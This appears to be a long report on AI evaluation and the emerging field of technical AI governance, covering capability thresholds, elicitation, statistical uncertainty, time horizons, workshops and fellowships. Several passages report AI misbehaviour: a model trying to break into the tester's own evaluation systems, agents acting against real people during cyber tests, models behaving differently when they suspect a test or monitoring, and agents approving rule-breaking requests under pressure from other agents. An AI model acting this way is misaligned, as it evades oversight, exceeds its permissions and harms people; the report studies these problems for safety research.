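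In November it had to make the same judgement about Claude Mythos 5.2. Nobody can responsibly ask people to design a weapon as a test, so experts worked with the model on substitute tasks. One task concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people, and another concerned rare earths. Graders then scored the teams' reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the results.

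Graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic inferred that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. It decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. It released the model in two forms, Fable for general use and Mythos with looser safeguards.

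Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what number would have led to a different one. The threshold is described in words, and Anthropic had not named a score that would meet it. Fifteen days is nearly twice 8.4, but a reader cannot tell whether thirty would have met the threshold. A fixed number would also be flawed, since a model could save experts a month of reading and still be useless at the hard part. But without one, a company can treat every increase as modest, and its staff have commercial reasons to do so.

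The estimates of time saved also depend on participants' judgments of how long the tasks would have taken without the model. A comparison group doing the same tasks without the model would provide better evidence. The sample is small, too. Even if the 16 participants had answered independently, a result of 13 out of 16 would be compatible with a true proportion from about 57% to 93%.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

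A government worried about misuse needs to know what a skilled and patient user could get a model to do. Finding this out is called elicitation, and a tester who does it badly will underestimate the danger.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an American non-profit, tests frontier models. Staff first connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. They try out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The actual test uses different tasks, so staff cannot accidentally tune the scaffold to them. METR runs each task six times, about 1,000 runs in all, then checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish and whether it cheated. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

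Refusals are another source of error, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the company therefore tested a "helpful-only" variant, with reduced safety training, when measuring how well the model could run a covert influence campaign.

A model's score also depends on how long it thinks before answering. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, summarises a talk in which Noam Brown of OpenAI gave an example. GPT-5.5 scored 82% on one cybersecurity test and its predecessor scored 79%, although GPT-5.5 was far better in use. The scores were close because the older model had thought for longer. The newest models are still improving after tens of millions of tokens, so testers cannot let every model think until it stops improving. Brown suggests testing at several computing budgets and extrapolating.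 A regulator would then have to say how much computing a determined attacker could afford, which no benchmark can measure.

Cheating causes the opposite error, a score that is too high. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI built a monitor to look for cheating and treats its counts as a lower bound, since the monitor may miss some attempts. In one cyber test that a set-up mistake had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems.

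Realistic tests can also harm people. In some cyber tests, AISI gave AI agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after this incident, which it reported in August 2026. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. These precautions seem right to me for safety, but they could make the measured ability lower than an attacker's.

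### What a score of 60% can show

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks. Another 100 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. If the tasks are independent, the usual 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* tasks is:

*margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

If a model scores 60% on 100 tasks, the margin of error is 9.6 points, so the interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. A rival that scores 68% on a separate set of 100 tasks is not clearly better. The margin of error on the 8-point gap is about 13 points, so the rival could be anywhere from 5 points worse to 21 points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point gap, a tester would need about 560 tasks for each model.

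Giving both models the same tasks makes it possible to tell them apart with fewer tasks. Suppose both solve the same 58 tasks, the first model alone solves 2 more, and the rival alone solves 10 more. The totals are still 60 and 68, but the comparison now depends only on the 12 tasks where the models differ. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen only about 4% of the time.

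Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If the 100 tasks are 20 groups of five near-copies, a model that solves one task in a group will tend to solve all five. The test then effectively has closer to 20 tasks than 100, and the interval around 60% widens to about 40–80%.

Anka Reuel, who co-led the 2024 list of open problems, gave the example of an agent that screens people for benefits at the Washington conference described in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*. The agent's reported accuracy is 90%, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. The figure also doesn't distinguish between rejecting eligible people and approving ineligible ones. These mistakes cause different harms, and an agency buying the agent needs to know which kind it makes.

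Measurements can be too uncertain to show whether a company has crossed a threshold it set for itself. Anthropic checks, among other things, whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its research and development, and in September 2026 it said that its internal measures showed none. In November METR estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks the company should have declared the threshold crossed. An estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 cannot settle whether the pace has doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models of mid-July, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A policy therefore needs to specify what happens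 when the evidence doesn't establish whether a threshold has been crossed.

### Measuring the right thing

Adding tasks to a test will not help if the test has low construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what its users claim it measures. Reuel's example was HealthBench, which OpenAI used to support the claim that GPT-5 can help people make decisions about their healthcare. Reuel objected that OpenAI had never matched the questions to clinically recognised conditions or shown that a higher score predicts better outcomes for patients.

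Biology tests have a further problem, which Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio described in Seoul. Experts write the questions and the answer key, and the key records what experts generally believe. The latest models can predict that consensus better than most individual experts, so they match or beat the human score. Harder questions don't help, because experts have no consensus on the answers at the frontier of a subject. SecureBio instead describes a real but unpublished experiment to the model and asks it to predict the result.

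An alignment test measures what a model will do when it has the opportunity to misbehave. AISI calls this a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring capability, or what the model can do. Serious failures are also rare. If a model deletes a company's database once in 10,000 sessions, a tester who runs 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of never seeing it happen.

### Human baselines and time horizons

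A benchmark score means little to a legislator. METR's time horizon converts it into a more familiar measure, the length of task an AI agent can complete, based on how long the task takes a human expert. The agent itself usually works several times faster.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks. It averages the successful times using the geometric mean, so that one very slow person does not dominate the result. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates instead.

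It then fits a curve for each model, which can be written as:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)*

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *k* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. With a horizon of four hours and *k* equal to 1, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on one-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks.

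A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job. The tasks are mostly programming, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the experts attempt them without the background that an employee would have. METR thinks its times probably overestimate what a professional would need in a familiar job. However, counting only successful attempts could make the times too short, because people who would have taken longest may have given up. A model's success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Testing a model on six different tasks therefore provides much more information than running one task six times.

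In 2025 METR used the measure to help judge the risk from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, which was in line with the existing trend. METR had earlier judged that further small improvements were unlikely to let such models automate AI research or copy themselves beyond human control, so it concluded that the new model was low-risk.

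METR (2026) released an enlarged task set in January, but it still had few tasks that the newest models could not do. The technology site The Decoder reported that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Finding the task length at which a model fails half the time requires plenty of tasks that it fails, and the set had hardly any. If horizons double every six months, the difference between 8.5 and 55 hours is about 16 months of progress. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicted in April that intervals this wide would stop METR from telling leading models apart.

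METR's later outside evaluations of Anthropic's models rely less on its own measurements and more on the company's evidence. In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and supplemented this with its own tests over ten working days of access. METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.2 had improved substantially on tasks with checkable answers. It based this finding mostly on one contest in training a small language model and on what Anthropic had told it. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

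### Building a science of evaluation

Researchers anticipated some of these weaknesses. In January 2024 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *We Need a Science of Evals* that evaluation was too immature for how heavily companies and governments relied on it, partly because small changes, such as rewording a prompt, could alter the results. In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), Laura Weidinger and colleagues drew lessons from the testing of aircraft, cars and medicines. They wanted measures that apply to real-world performance, regular revision of those measures, and institutions with shared norms for testing.

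Evaluation software has advanced the most. In 2024, AISI released Inspect, an open-source toolkit for evaluations. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that runs the model on them, and a scorer, so a second team can rerun a test or change only the scaffold. In June 2026, AISI also began releasing parts of the research software behind its own evaluations. METR (2026) has publicly released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on a very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it.

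Reporting standards are less advanced. The EvalEval Coalition is working on what developers should disclose about a test so that readers can judge whether the score supports the claim. Readers cannot judge this from the use of shared software, because two laboratories can run the same badly chosen questions in Inspect and get the same misleading answer.

Governments have started to test AI systems together. South Korea and Singapore spent six months studying whether AI agents leak data, using twelve scenarios and two independent sets of testing software. Both found that an agent can complete a task perfectly and still leak sensitive information. Matching results from two separately built sets of software are better evidence than repeated results from one, since the same programming error is unlikely to occur in both. Myuhng-Joo Kim of Korea's AI safety institute concluded that countries can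 cooperate on testing without having the same laws. In May 2026, AISI agreed with its Australian counterpart to work on good practice in evaluation.

### Models that suspect a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves roughly the same in tests as elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that allow people to oversee AI systems were weakening. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 in 96% of cases considered whether it was being evaluated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 also reported this figure in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some of the changes came faster than AISI had expected.

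To consider the possibility of a test is not the same as to believe in it or to act on it. Other researchers have measured different things under the name of evaluation awareness:

| What the testers counted | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model considered whether it was in a test | Mythos 5.2 | 96% |
| Audit transcripts in which signs of awareness inside the model were linked to a choice it made | Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
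| Tests that the model correctly identified as tests | Opus 4.6 | 80% |
| Interactions in which the model disclosed that awareness | Opus 4.6 | 2.3% |

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the second figure, which comes from Anthropic. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes the AISI tests that produced the last two. The gap between 80% and 2.3% suggests that testers who only read what a model writes will miss most cases of evaluation awareness.

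Policymakers need to know how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in only 0.4% of them. If it is suspicious half the time in ordinary use, it will misbehave 5% of the time there, more than ten times as often. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of this effect for Mythos 5.2.

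Experiments on other models suggest that the effect is real. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. At the Seoul workshop, Lu Wang of the University of Michigan described models that complied more often when they believed someone was monitoring them. The gap grew as the stated chance of monitoring rose. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to a model's internals, so that they can look for unexpressed suspicion of being tested and try to suppress it.

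Outside evaluators have often had much less. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing.

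Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then turns to training and safeguards. Reassurance based on limited ability does not last as models improve. It also depends on knowing where the limits are, and in June METR had found no upper limit on its hardest software tasks for Mythos 5, one of the main models in the report. METR had other reasons to think that Mythos 5 could not fully automate long research projects, such as the mistakes the model made on open-ended work. But these are expert judgements, and a regulator who wanted to challenge them would have no score to cite.

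### Where evaluation belongs

Much of AI evaluation came from outside technical AI governance. Machine-learning researchers have used shared benchmarks for decades, mainly to rank systems and guide their development. Psychometrics, the science of testing people, supplied the idea of construct validity. METR's curve has the same form as one psychometricians use to relate a person's ability to a question's difficulty. Psychometricians usually estimate difficulty from test-takers' answers, whereas METR uses how long human experts take.

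There is a good case that evaluation is becoming a field of its own. It has specialist organisations, shared software and a literature on its methods, and an evaluator can have a full career without thinking about chips or treaties. Many evaluators present their work as AI safety, as they did in Seoul. Companies also run most of the same tests to improve and sell their products, whether or not any government is interested.

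People in technical AI governance nevertheless treat evaluation as part of their field. The 2024 problem list includes it under assessment, one of its capacities. At a governance workshop run by EurIPS (2025), a European machine-learning conference, staff from the EU AI Office and AISI spoke about evaluations on the same day as lawyers and insurance specialists spoke about liability. Carlos Mougan, an AI Office speaker, had helped to organise ICML's workshop on technical AI governance earlier that year. But the EurIPS programme shows only that its organisers thought the subjects belonged together.

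Better evidence comes from problems that neither benchmarking nor psychometrics had much reason to solve. Ben Bucknall raised one in Washington. A company may test one version of a model and then serve customers another, perhaps a compressed version at busy times or an unannounced update. Users have no reliable way to find out, and an evaluation of the first version may be of little use for judging the second. Secure hardware might solve this by attesting which version produced an answer. An evaluator who needs this has to work with the people who verify data centres.

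Kim also asked which models a government should test at all. Laws use compute thresholds because compute is easy to measure, but a small specialised model can be dangerous, and tools or autonomy can make an ordinary model more dangerous. Kim would combine compute with demonstrated ability, autonomy, the tools a model can use, how widely people use it and how sensitive the setting is. Someone would have to turn these criteria into a rule that a company can apply before testing its model.

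Policy also changes what counts as a good test. When every leading model gets nearly full marks, a benchmark designer can replace the test with a harder one, but a regulator who relied on the models' failures as evidence of safety has lost that evidence and has to decide about the next release before the harder test exists. METR tried to set an upper limit for Mythos 5 in response to this need, which would not have arisen if the goal were only to rank models. This part of evaluation fits the definition of technical AI governance well, while improving benchmarks in general still belongs to machine learning.

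## Workshops, journals and peer review

A researcher who has tested a model for a regulator, or designed a way to inspect a data centre, needs other people to judge the work. Machine-learning researchers rely mostly on large annual conferences for this. Accepted papers go into permanent proceedings, and employers value them highly. The conferences also host workshops, which are short meetings on narrower subjects for presenting brief or unfinished papers. Many workshops are non-archival, meaning they publish no formal proceedings, so authors can usually submit the same work to a conference or journal later.

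### Vancouver, 2025

ICML held its first workshop on technical AI governance in Vancouver on 19 July 2025. The eight organisers were Ben Bucknall, Lisa Soder, Carlos Mougan, Siddharth Swaroop, Fazl Barez, Anka Reuel, Michael Osborne and Robert Trager. They came from both machine learning and policy, and included people such as Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, and Trager, who works at Oxford's school of government. Osborne, Trager and Bucknall had already spoken together in October 2024 at an hour-long "researcher mixer" on technical AI governance, according to OxTalks, the university's events listing.

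The organisers wanted regulators to attend, and before the event Soder announced in *Technical Infrastructure for AI oversight* that representatives of the EU AI Office, Britain's AISI and their American and Canadian counterparts would take part. Soder's questions for the day were practical ones for a government, such as how to detect problematic training data and make outside audits reliable.

ICML's programme lists 27 papers, five presented as short talks and 22 as posters. The papers have 163 different authors in total, and one of the papers has 34. Only three people (Lennart Heim, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani) were on more than one paper. The programme leaves out rejected papers, so it doesn't show the acceptance rate.

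The workshop reportedly took papers of up to four pages and was non-archival. Four pages are enough to present a method and its main result, but tight for proving that a protocol is secure and also explaining how a ministry would use it. Authors did get early comments, though, and met possible employers. TAIG @ ICML's event page, *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025*, records 225 people at the social that evening, where AI safety institutes held a recruiting hour. The social was open to anyone interested, so the figure is only a rough guide to the workshop's size.

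### Two kinds of reviewer

The organisers reportedly had both technical and policy experts review each paper, which is unusual for a machine-learning workshop. This practice is directly relevant to whether technical AI governance has reviewers of its own.

Suppose a paper presents a tool that can tell, with 95% accuracy, whether a given novel was in a model's training data. The technical reviewer checks the experiment, and the policy reviewer checks that regulators want such a tool. Whether 95% accuracy would support a fine depends on how often the tool flags novels the developer didn't use and on what a court would accept. Each reviewer could reasonably leave that question to the other.

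On this reading, the rule pairs a machine learning reviewer with a policy reviewer because the field has to draw its reviewers from other disciplines. Each reviewer applies the standards of their own discipline. A cryptography conference, by contrast, can rely on cryptographers alone to review its papers.

But joint review could also produce a common standard. A policy expert who sees a technical colleague ask for the false-alarm rate in one paper may ask for it unprompted in the next. The technical reviewer may learn to ask who would run the tool and what the developer could refuse to hand over. After a few years, the two might write much the same review. This would require reviewers to read each other's reports, argue about them and come back the following year, because they would learn very little if they sent in separate scores and never met.

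Which papers get in also depends on how a workshop handles disagreement between the two reviewers. If papers are scored out of 10 and need an average of 6, a paper with a 9 from the technical reviewer and a 3 from the policy reviewer is accepted. If both scores have to reach 6, it is rejected. Averaging lets in work that is excellent by the standards of one field but of little interest to the other, while requiring a 6 from each reviewer favours work that both fields can use. At most workshops the organisers settle such cases, and here several of them had spent years working between machine learning and policy. They were probably the closest the field had in 2025 to its own reviewers.

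### Seoul, 2026

Organisers who want to repeat a workshop at ICML have to apply again each year. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* describes how the two workshop chairs for 2026, Neu and Paquette, chose among the proposals. They received 247, up from about 150 the year before, and had room for 44. A first reading left about 70, all of which they thought would have made great workshops. They then grouped these by topic, compared them side by side and discussed the final choices on video calls, without outside reviewers. They admit that some decisions reflected their "personal taste as scientists".

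The two machine-learning researchers who selected ICML's workshops excluded topics that were irrelevant to the conference's audience or whose relevance the applicants had not argued clearly. They also decided case by case whether a group that had already run a workshop should get another or make way for new organisers. Both criteria matter for a young field. Technical AI governance got its second workshop, but the researchers could fairly have refused it.

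In their proposal, Soder and Wei wrote that the field "lacks a consistent, dedicated venue for sharing research". They had a reason to stress this gap, since they were competing for one of 44 places, but the complaint was hard to dispute because the field's main workshop had met only once.

The workshop met on 10 July 2026 under the name Technical AI Governance Research, or TAIGR. ICML's listing for the same day includes a workshop on AI for law and another, Trustworthy AI for Good, that aimed to connect AI safety researchers with people in policy and governance. There was also a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, whose previous edition had drawn more than 600 people. Someone interested in all four could not attend them all in full. Yani Ioannou, who had co-written a paper for the 2025 governance workshop, was helping to organise a workshop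 that day on symmetries in the weights of neural networks. This is an example of a rotating exchange, in which a machine-learning researcher contributes to governance one year and is busy with machine learning the next.

At least seven papers went through TAIGR's review. Six were from MIRI, and they show how wide the workshop's range was. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks which events could leave governments unable to restrain AI later, such as the spread of hardware or the release of models that can automate AI research. The paper has no experiment, so readers have to judge whether its political reasoning is plausible. Cankaya's paper on reproducing a model's calculations exactly, which won a best-paper award, can be tested by checking whether the digits match. Scher describes *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* as early work, which a workshop can accept more easily than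 a journal could.

The paper from outside MIRI is *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a pilot study based on public documents. Its authors thank TAIGR's anonymous reviewers for their suggestions, so the review process provided feedback as well as decisions on acceptance.

One person would probably struggle to review both Barnett and Cankaya with equal confidence. Established fields have this problem too, since a political scientist who studies voting may be a poor judge of work on ancient constitutions. But political scientists share some early training that gives them a rough idea of what good work elsewhere in the discipline looks like. TAIGR's reviewers had no such shared training, and the award went to a paper whose main result another researcher can check by running the code.

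The workshop's name has at least caught on as a label. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) describes a search of research on AI and statecraft published since 2018. The search used a list of "TAIGR method terms" to find relevant papers, and the best candidates were then coded partly by whether they used TAIGR evaluation methods. This treats TAIGR as a kind of research that coders can recognise in an abstract, which requires more agreement about what the term means than a workshop title does, though coders can also learn to recognise a topic that isn't a discipline.

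### Who came back

A field with its own reviewers needs people who return. One way to look for them is to compare the full names of the eight organisers and 163 authors in ICML's 2025 programme with the names known for 2026. The 2026 names are the two organisers in ICML's listing, Soder and Wei, and the nine people who wrote MIRI's six papers. Five of these eleven were also there in 2025:

| Person | Role in 2025 | Role in 2026 |
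|---|---|---|
| Lisa Soder | Organiser | Organiser |
| Kevin Wei | Author | Organiser |
| Peter Barnett | Author | Author |
| Aaron Scher | Author | Author |
| Robi Rahman | Author | Author |

Five returning authors out of eleven overstates the continuity, because all the 2026 authors in the count were on papers from a single institute devoted to the subject, where one would expect people to return. Those five are only 3% of the 171 people from 2025, but the true share could be higher, because others may have written papers that the count does not cover.

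Wei's case is the most informative because Wei went from author to organiser in a year, and so began to judge the field's work as well as produce it. One case is not a pattern, but there would be more like it if a new field were forming.

The same people also meet at other events. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* covers nine speakers at that year's Washington conference. Four of them had contributed to the 2025 workshop, Reuel and Bucknall as organisers and Stephen Casper and Patricia Paskov as authors. Soder and Mougan later took part in the EurIPS governance workshop in December 2025, where Bill Marino, another Vancouver author, presented a paper on the gaps between AI regulation and machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data). These people form a recognisable circle, but a well-run exchange between machine learning and policy would have one too.

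### Washington, Copenhagen and Hong Kong

The Washington conference is meant to bring technical work to policymakers. FAR.AI runs it with RAND and two Washington think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for a New American Security. The organisers of the first conference, on 31 May and 1 June 2025, wrote in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* that they wanted to "build strong networks within technical AI governance". More than 150 people came, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025), and more than 200 came to the second conference, in March 2026.

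The conference consists of talks, so speakers can present results long before peer review, and a congressional aide could use them the following week. In 2026, Paskov of RAND presented preliminary tests of how AI agents influence one another. Agents normally approved 5% of requests that broke the rules. They approved 11% when the requesting agent was instructed to coerce them and 14% when it was instructed to persuade them.

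There is a case for this kind of haste. Ze Shen Chin of the AI Standards Lab told the same audience that the formal European standards for the EU AI Act had missed a deadline in April 2025 and another in August. The Code of Practice, which came from a different process with expert chairs, was confirmed as adequate one day before the obligations it covers took effect. Journals are also slow compared with politics. The list of open problems took nine months to reach a journal, and by then the American executive order behind one of its questions was no longer in force. But a conference talk gives policymakers no independent check on the result, and they are the least able to check it themselves.

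The organisers of the EurIPS Workshop on Private AI Governance in Copenhagen did use peer review. Private governance means oversight through arrangements such as insurance, certification and procurement, as a complement to regulation. EurIPS's *Beyond Regulation* lists speakers from the EU AI Office and AISI, as well as people from Apollo Research and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The workshop's *Call for papers* gave authors a choice of two categories, "less-technical" work on how markets and institutions should operate, for example through liability insurance, and work on technical tools, such as watermarks and benchmarks.

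The Copenhagen organisers sorted papers by parent field at submission, whereas the Vancouver organisers assigned reviewers from both fields to the same paper. Sorting makes it easier to find a competent reviewer, but pairing reviewers lets the two fields disagree about the same work and is more likely to produce a common standard. The talks chosen for Copenhagen did mix the two categories. EurIPS gave spotlight slots to a paper on whether companies overcharge customers through the way they count tokens, one on incentives in regulation, and one on probes, which are small tools that read information from inside a model.

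A separate series also uses the initials TAIG. The International Workshop on Technologies for AI Governance, run from Hong Kong, met in Bologna in October 2025 alongside a European AI conference, as Borghesi (2025) announced in *2025 International Workshop on Technologies for AI Governance (TAIG)*. The next edition was due in Hong Kong on 27 and 28 November 2026. Its list of topics includes value alignment, human oversight, explainability and fairness, but not chips or the verification of data centres. None of the three people on its organising committee is listed as an organiser or author at the 2025 ICML workshop. Two groups have apparently arrived at nearly the same name for rather different subjects, which is another reason not to assume that everyone who uses the label works in the same field.

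Parts of technical AI governance have meanwhile gained their own workshops, hosted by different conferences. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* on assurance and verification, held alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major computer-security conference. In October, Stanford's AIMS Lab was to hold a workshop on the science of AI measurement at a conference on language models, for statisticians, psychometricians and economists as well as machine-learning researchers. STAIG, which treats AI governance as both a social and a technical problem, met at a 2025 conference on human-computer interaction and gave each four-page paper two anonymous reviews.

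These choices are sensible because a specialist in secure hardware gets better criticism from security researchers than from a general governance audience. But each such workshop makes it easier for verification researchers and evaluators to go a year without reading each other's papers.

### Permanent publication

No journal devoted to technical AI governance appears to exist. Authors who want a permanent, citable publication mostly submit to venues in other fields.

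ICML itself is the most prestigious of these. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that ICML received 24,661 submissions in 2026 and accepted 26.6% of them. The main track is for new methods, experiments or theory. A smaller position track, with 743 submissions, is for arguments about what the field of machine learning should do, and its papers generally do not present new technical results. Governance papers often combine the two, presenting a tool and then arguing for a rule that would use it, so researchers may have to cut one half or write two papers.

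People in technical AI governance have nevertheless published position papers from the start. In *Position* (2024), Reuel and several colleagues called for machine-learning researchers to take a larger part in governance. The paper appeared in ICML's proceedings a year before the Vancouver workshop. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, has a similar track. The track's 2025 papers, some of which *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) cites, include a call for NeurIPS to lead scientific consensus on AI policy and a paper on when comparisons between attacks on AI systems are valid.

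The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency allows longer papers. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) fills 44 pages of its proceedings and discusses how to govern technologies that people control through ordinary language. Six months earlier, Neumann and Singh had given a spotlight talk on a different governance paper at a workshop in Copenhagen. They could use the workshop for discussion and the conference for formal publication.

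| Route | What authors submit | Permanent publication |
|---|---|---|
| ICML governance workshop, 2025 | Short paper | No |
| Private governance workshop, Copenhagen | Paper of up to two or nine pages | No |
| Hong Kong TAIG series | Two-page abstract, then a full paper | Planned Springer volume |
| ICML position track | Argument about what the field should do | Yes |
| Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency | Full paper | Yes |
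| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | Journal article | Yes |

Two workshop series come close to having proceedings devoted to AI governance. The Hong Kong organisers plan to publish peer-reviewed full papers in a volume of Springer's *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*, with submissions due on 31 December 2026. AIGOV, a workshop at the general AI conference AAAI, includes accepted papers in workshop proceedings unless their authors opt out. Its third edition had an expected attendance of 120 to 150 and covered alignment, safety and companies' experience of deploying AI. Neither series is the main venue for work on compute and verification, and researchers in that area who submitted to either would be writing for different readers.

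The opt-out makes sense because many conferences refuse work that has already appeared in proceedings. An ambitious author may therefore prefer a workshop that publishes no formal proceedings. The *Call for Papers* for Regulatable ML, a 2025 workshop on making machine learning fit for regulation, also specifies a non-archival format. If the ICML governance workshop started formal proceedings, it might lose some of its best papers to conferences.

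The literature is therefore scattered. To find research, *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* had to combine papers from machine-learning venues with a collection on AI governance and safety and another on statecraft, for a total of 93,684 entries. Doctoral students face a similar problem when they publish. A prize-winning workshop paper may impress a government institute that already knows the workshop, but a university department will want a paper in proceedings it recognises, and the student will have to write that paper for another field's reviewers.

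## Training, careers and movement between employers

A student can now write a doctorate on technical AI governance with dedicated funding, although the degree will be in an older subject such as engineering. This option came too late for most of the people who have run the field's workshops. As far as their public profiles show, they trained in other subjects and then entered the field through a short fellowship, research in an established department, or a job at an institute that wanted their existing expertise.

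### Short fellowships

MATS, a nonprofit that trains researchers in AI safety and security, has a policy and governance track. The track's advertised streams for autumn 2026 included compute governance, AI verification, and auditing and evaluation standards, each with its own mentors. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs a more general programme. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* offers each fellow a supervisor and a free choice of project. Brewer and Barnett's *Announcing* (2025) invited applications for a small fellowship with MIRI's Technical Governance Team. ERA, in Cambridge, has separate tracks called AI Governance and Technical AI Governance.

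| Fellowship | Length | Pay | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals | Berkeley or London |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | Berkeley or London |
| GovAI research track, winter 2027 | Three months | £12,000 | London |
| ERA, winter 2027 | 10 weeks | £10,000 | Cambridge |
| MIRI, 2026 | 8 weeks | $1,200 a week | Remote, after a first week in Berkeley |

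It is hard to tell how many people these programmes add to the field. GovAI's announcement omits the number of places. MATS counts 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors, but these figures cover all its tracks, including biosecurity and experiments on AI models.

A MATS fellow learns mainly by doing one project. Mauricio Baker, who led one of the 2025 plans for checking international agreements, mentors the verification stream. He offered about an hour of meetings a week, plus written feedback on plans and drafts. About ten hours of meetings over ten weeks is enough to improve a project but not to teach someone statistics or computer architecture. Baker asked applicants for strong analysis and writing, good research judgement and some knowledge of the state of AI. Past fellows on the track have come from law, economics, history and journalism as well as computer science. Fellows are expected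 to finish with something a regulator or company could use, such as a policy memo or a technical specification.

GovAI comes closest to offering a course. Fellows spend two weeks exploring the subject before they settle on a proposal, and they attend weekly seminars and workshops on particular skills. GovAI has no strict degree requirements, and applicants can have expertise in computer science, risk management, Chinese studies or many other subjects. They take a 20-minute test of abstract reasoning, then a paid work test and an interview.

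MIRI expected more of applicants to its fellowship. It wanted people who already had experience in research or policy, cared deeply about existential risk (the danger of human extinction or a similar catastrophe) and could work alone for long stretches. Fellows would choose a project in the first week and spend seven weeks on it. One of the main goals was to find full-time staff.

One of MIRI's example projects is to find the hardware signals that best reveal training when an owner is trying to hide it. Another is to work out which legal powers an American president could use to halt AI development, and a third is to look for useful precedents in the history of arms control. MIRI treats all of these as parts of one subject, but each fellow does only one project. An engineer could therefore spend eight weeks on power readings and a lawyer eight weeks on presidential powers without either learning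 the other's methods.

Fellowships this short depend on earlier training in a parent field, but some can be extended. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months, and more than 80% of the fellows who apply get one. A fellow could then have well over a year of supervised research, which begins to resemble the early part of a doctorate.

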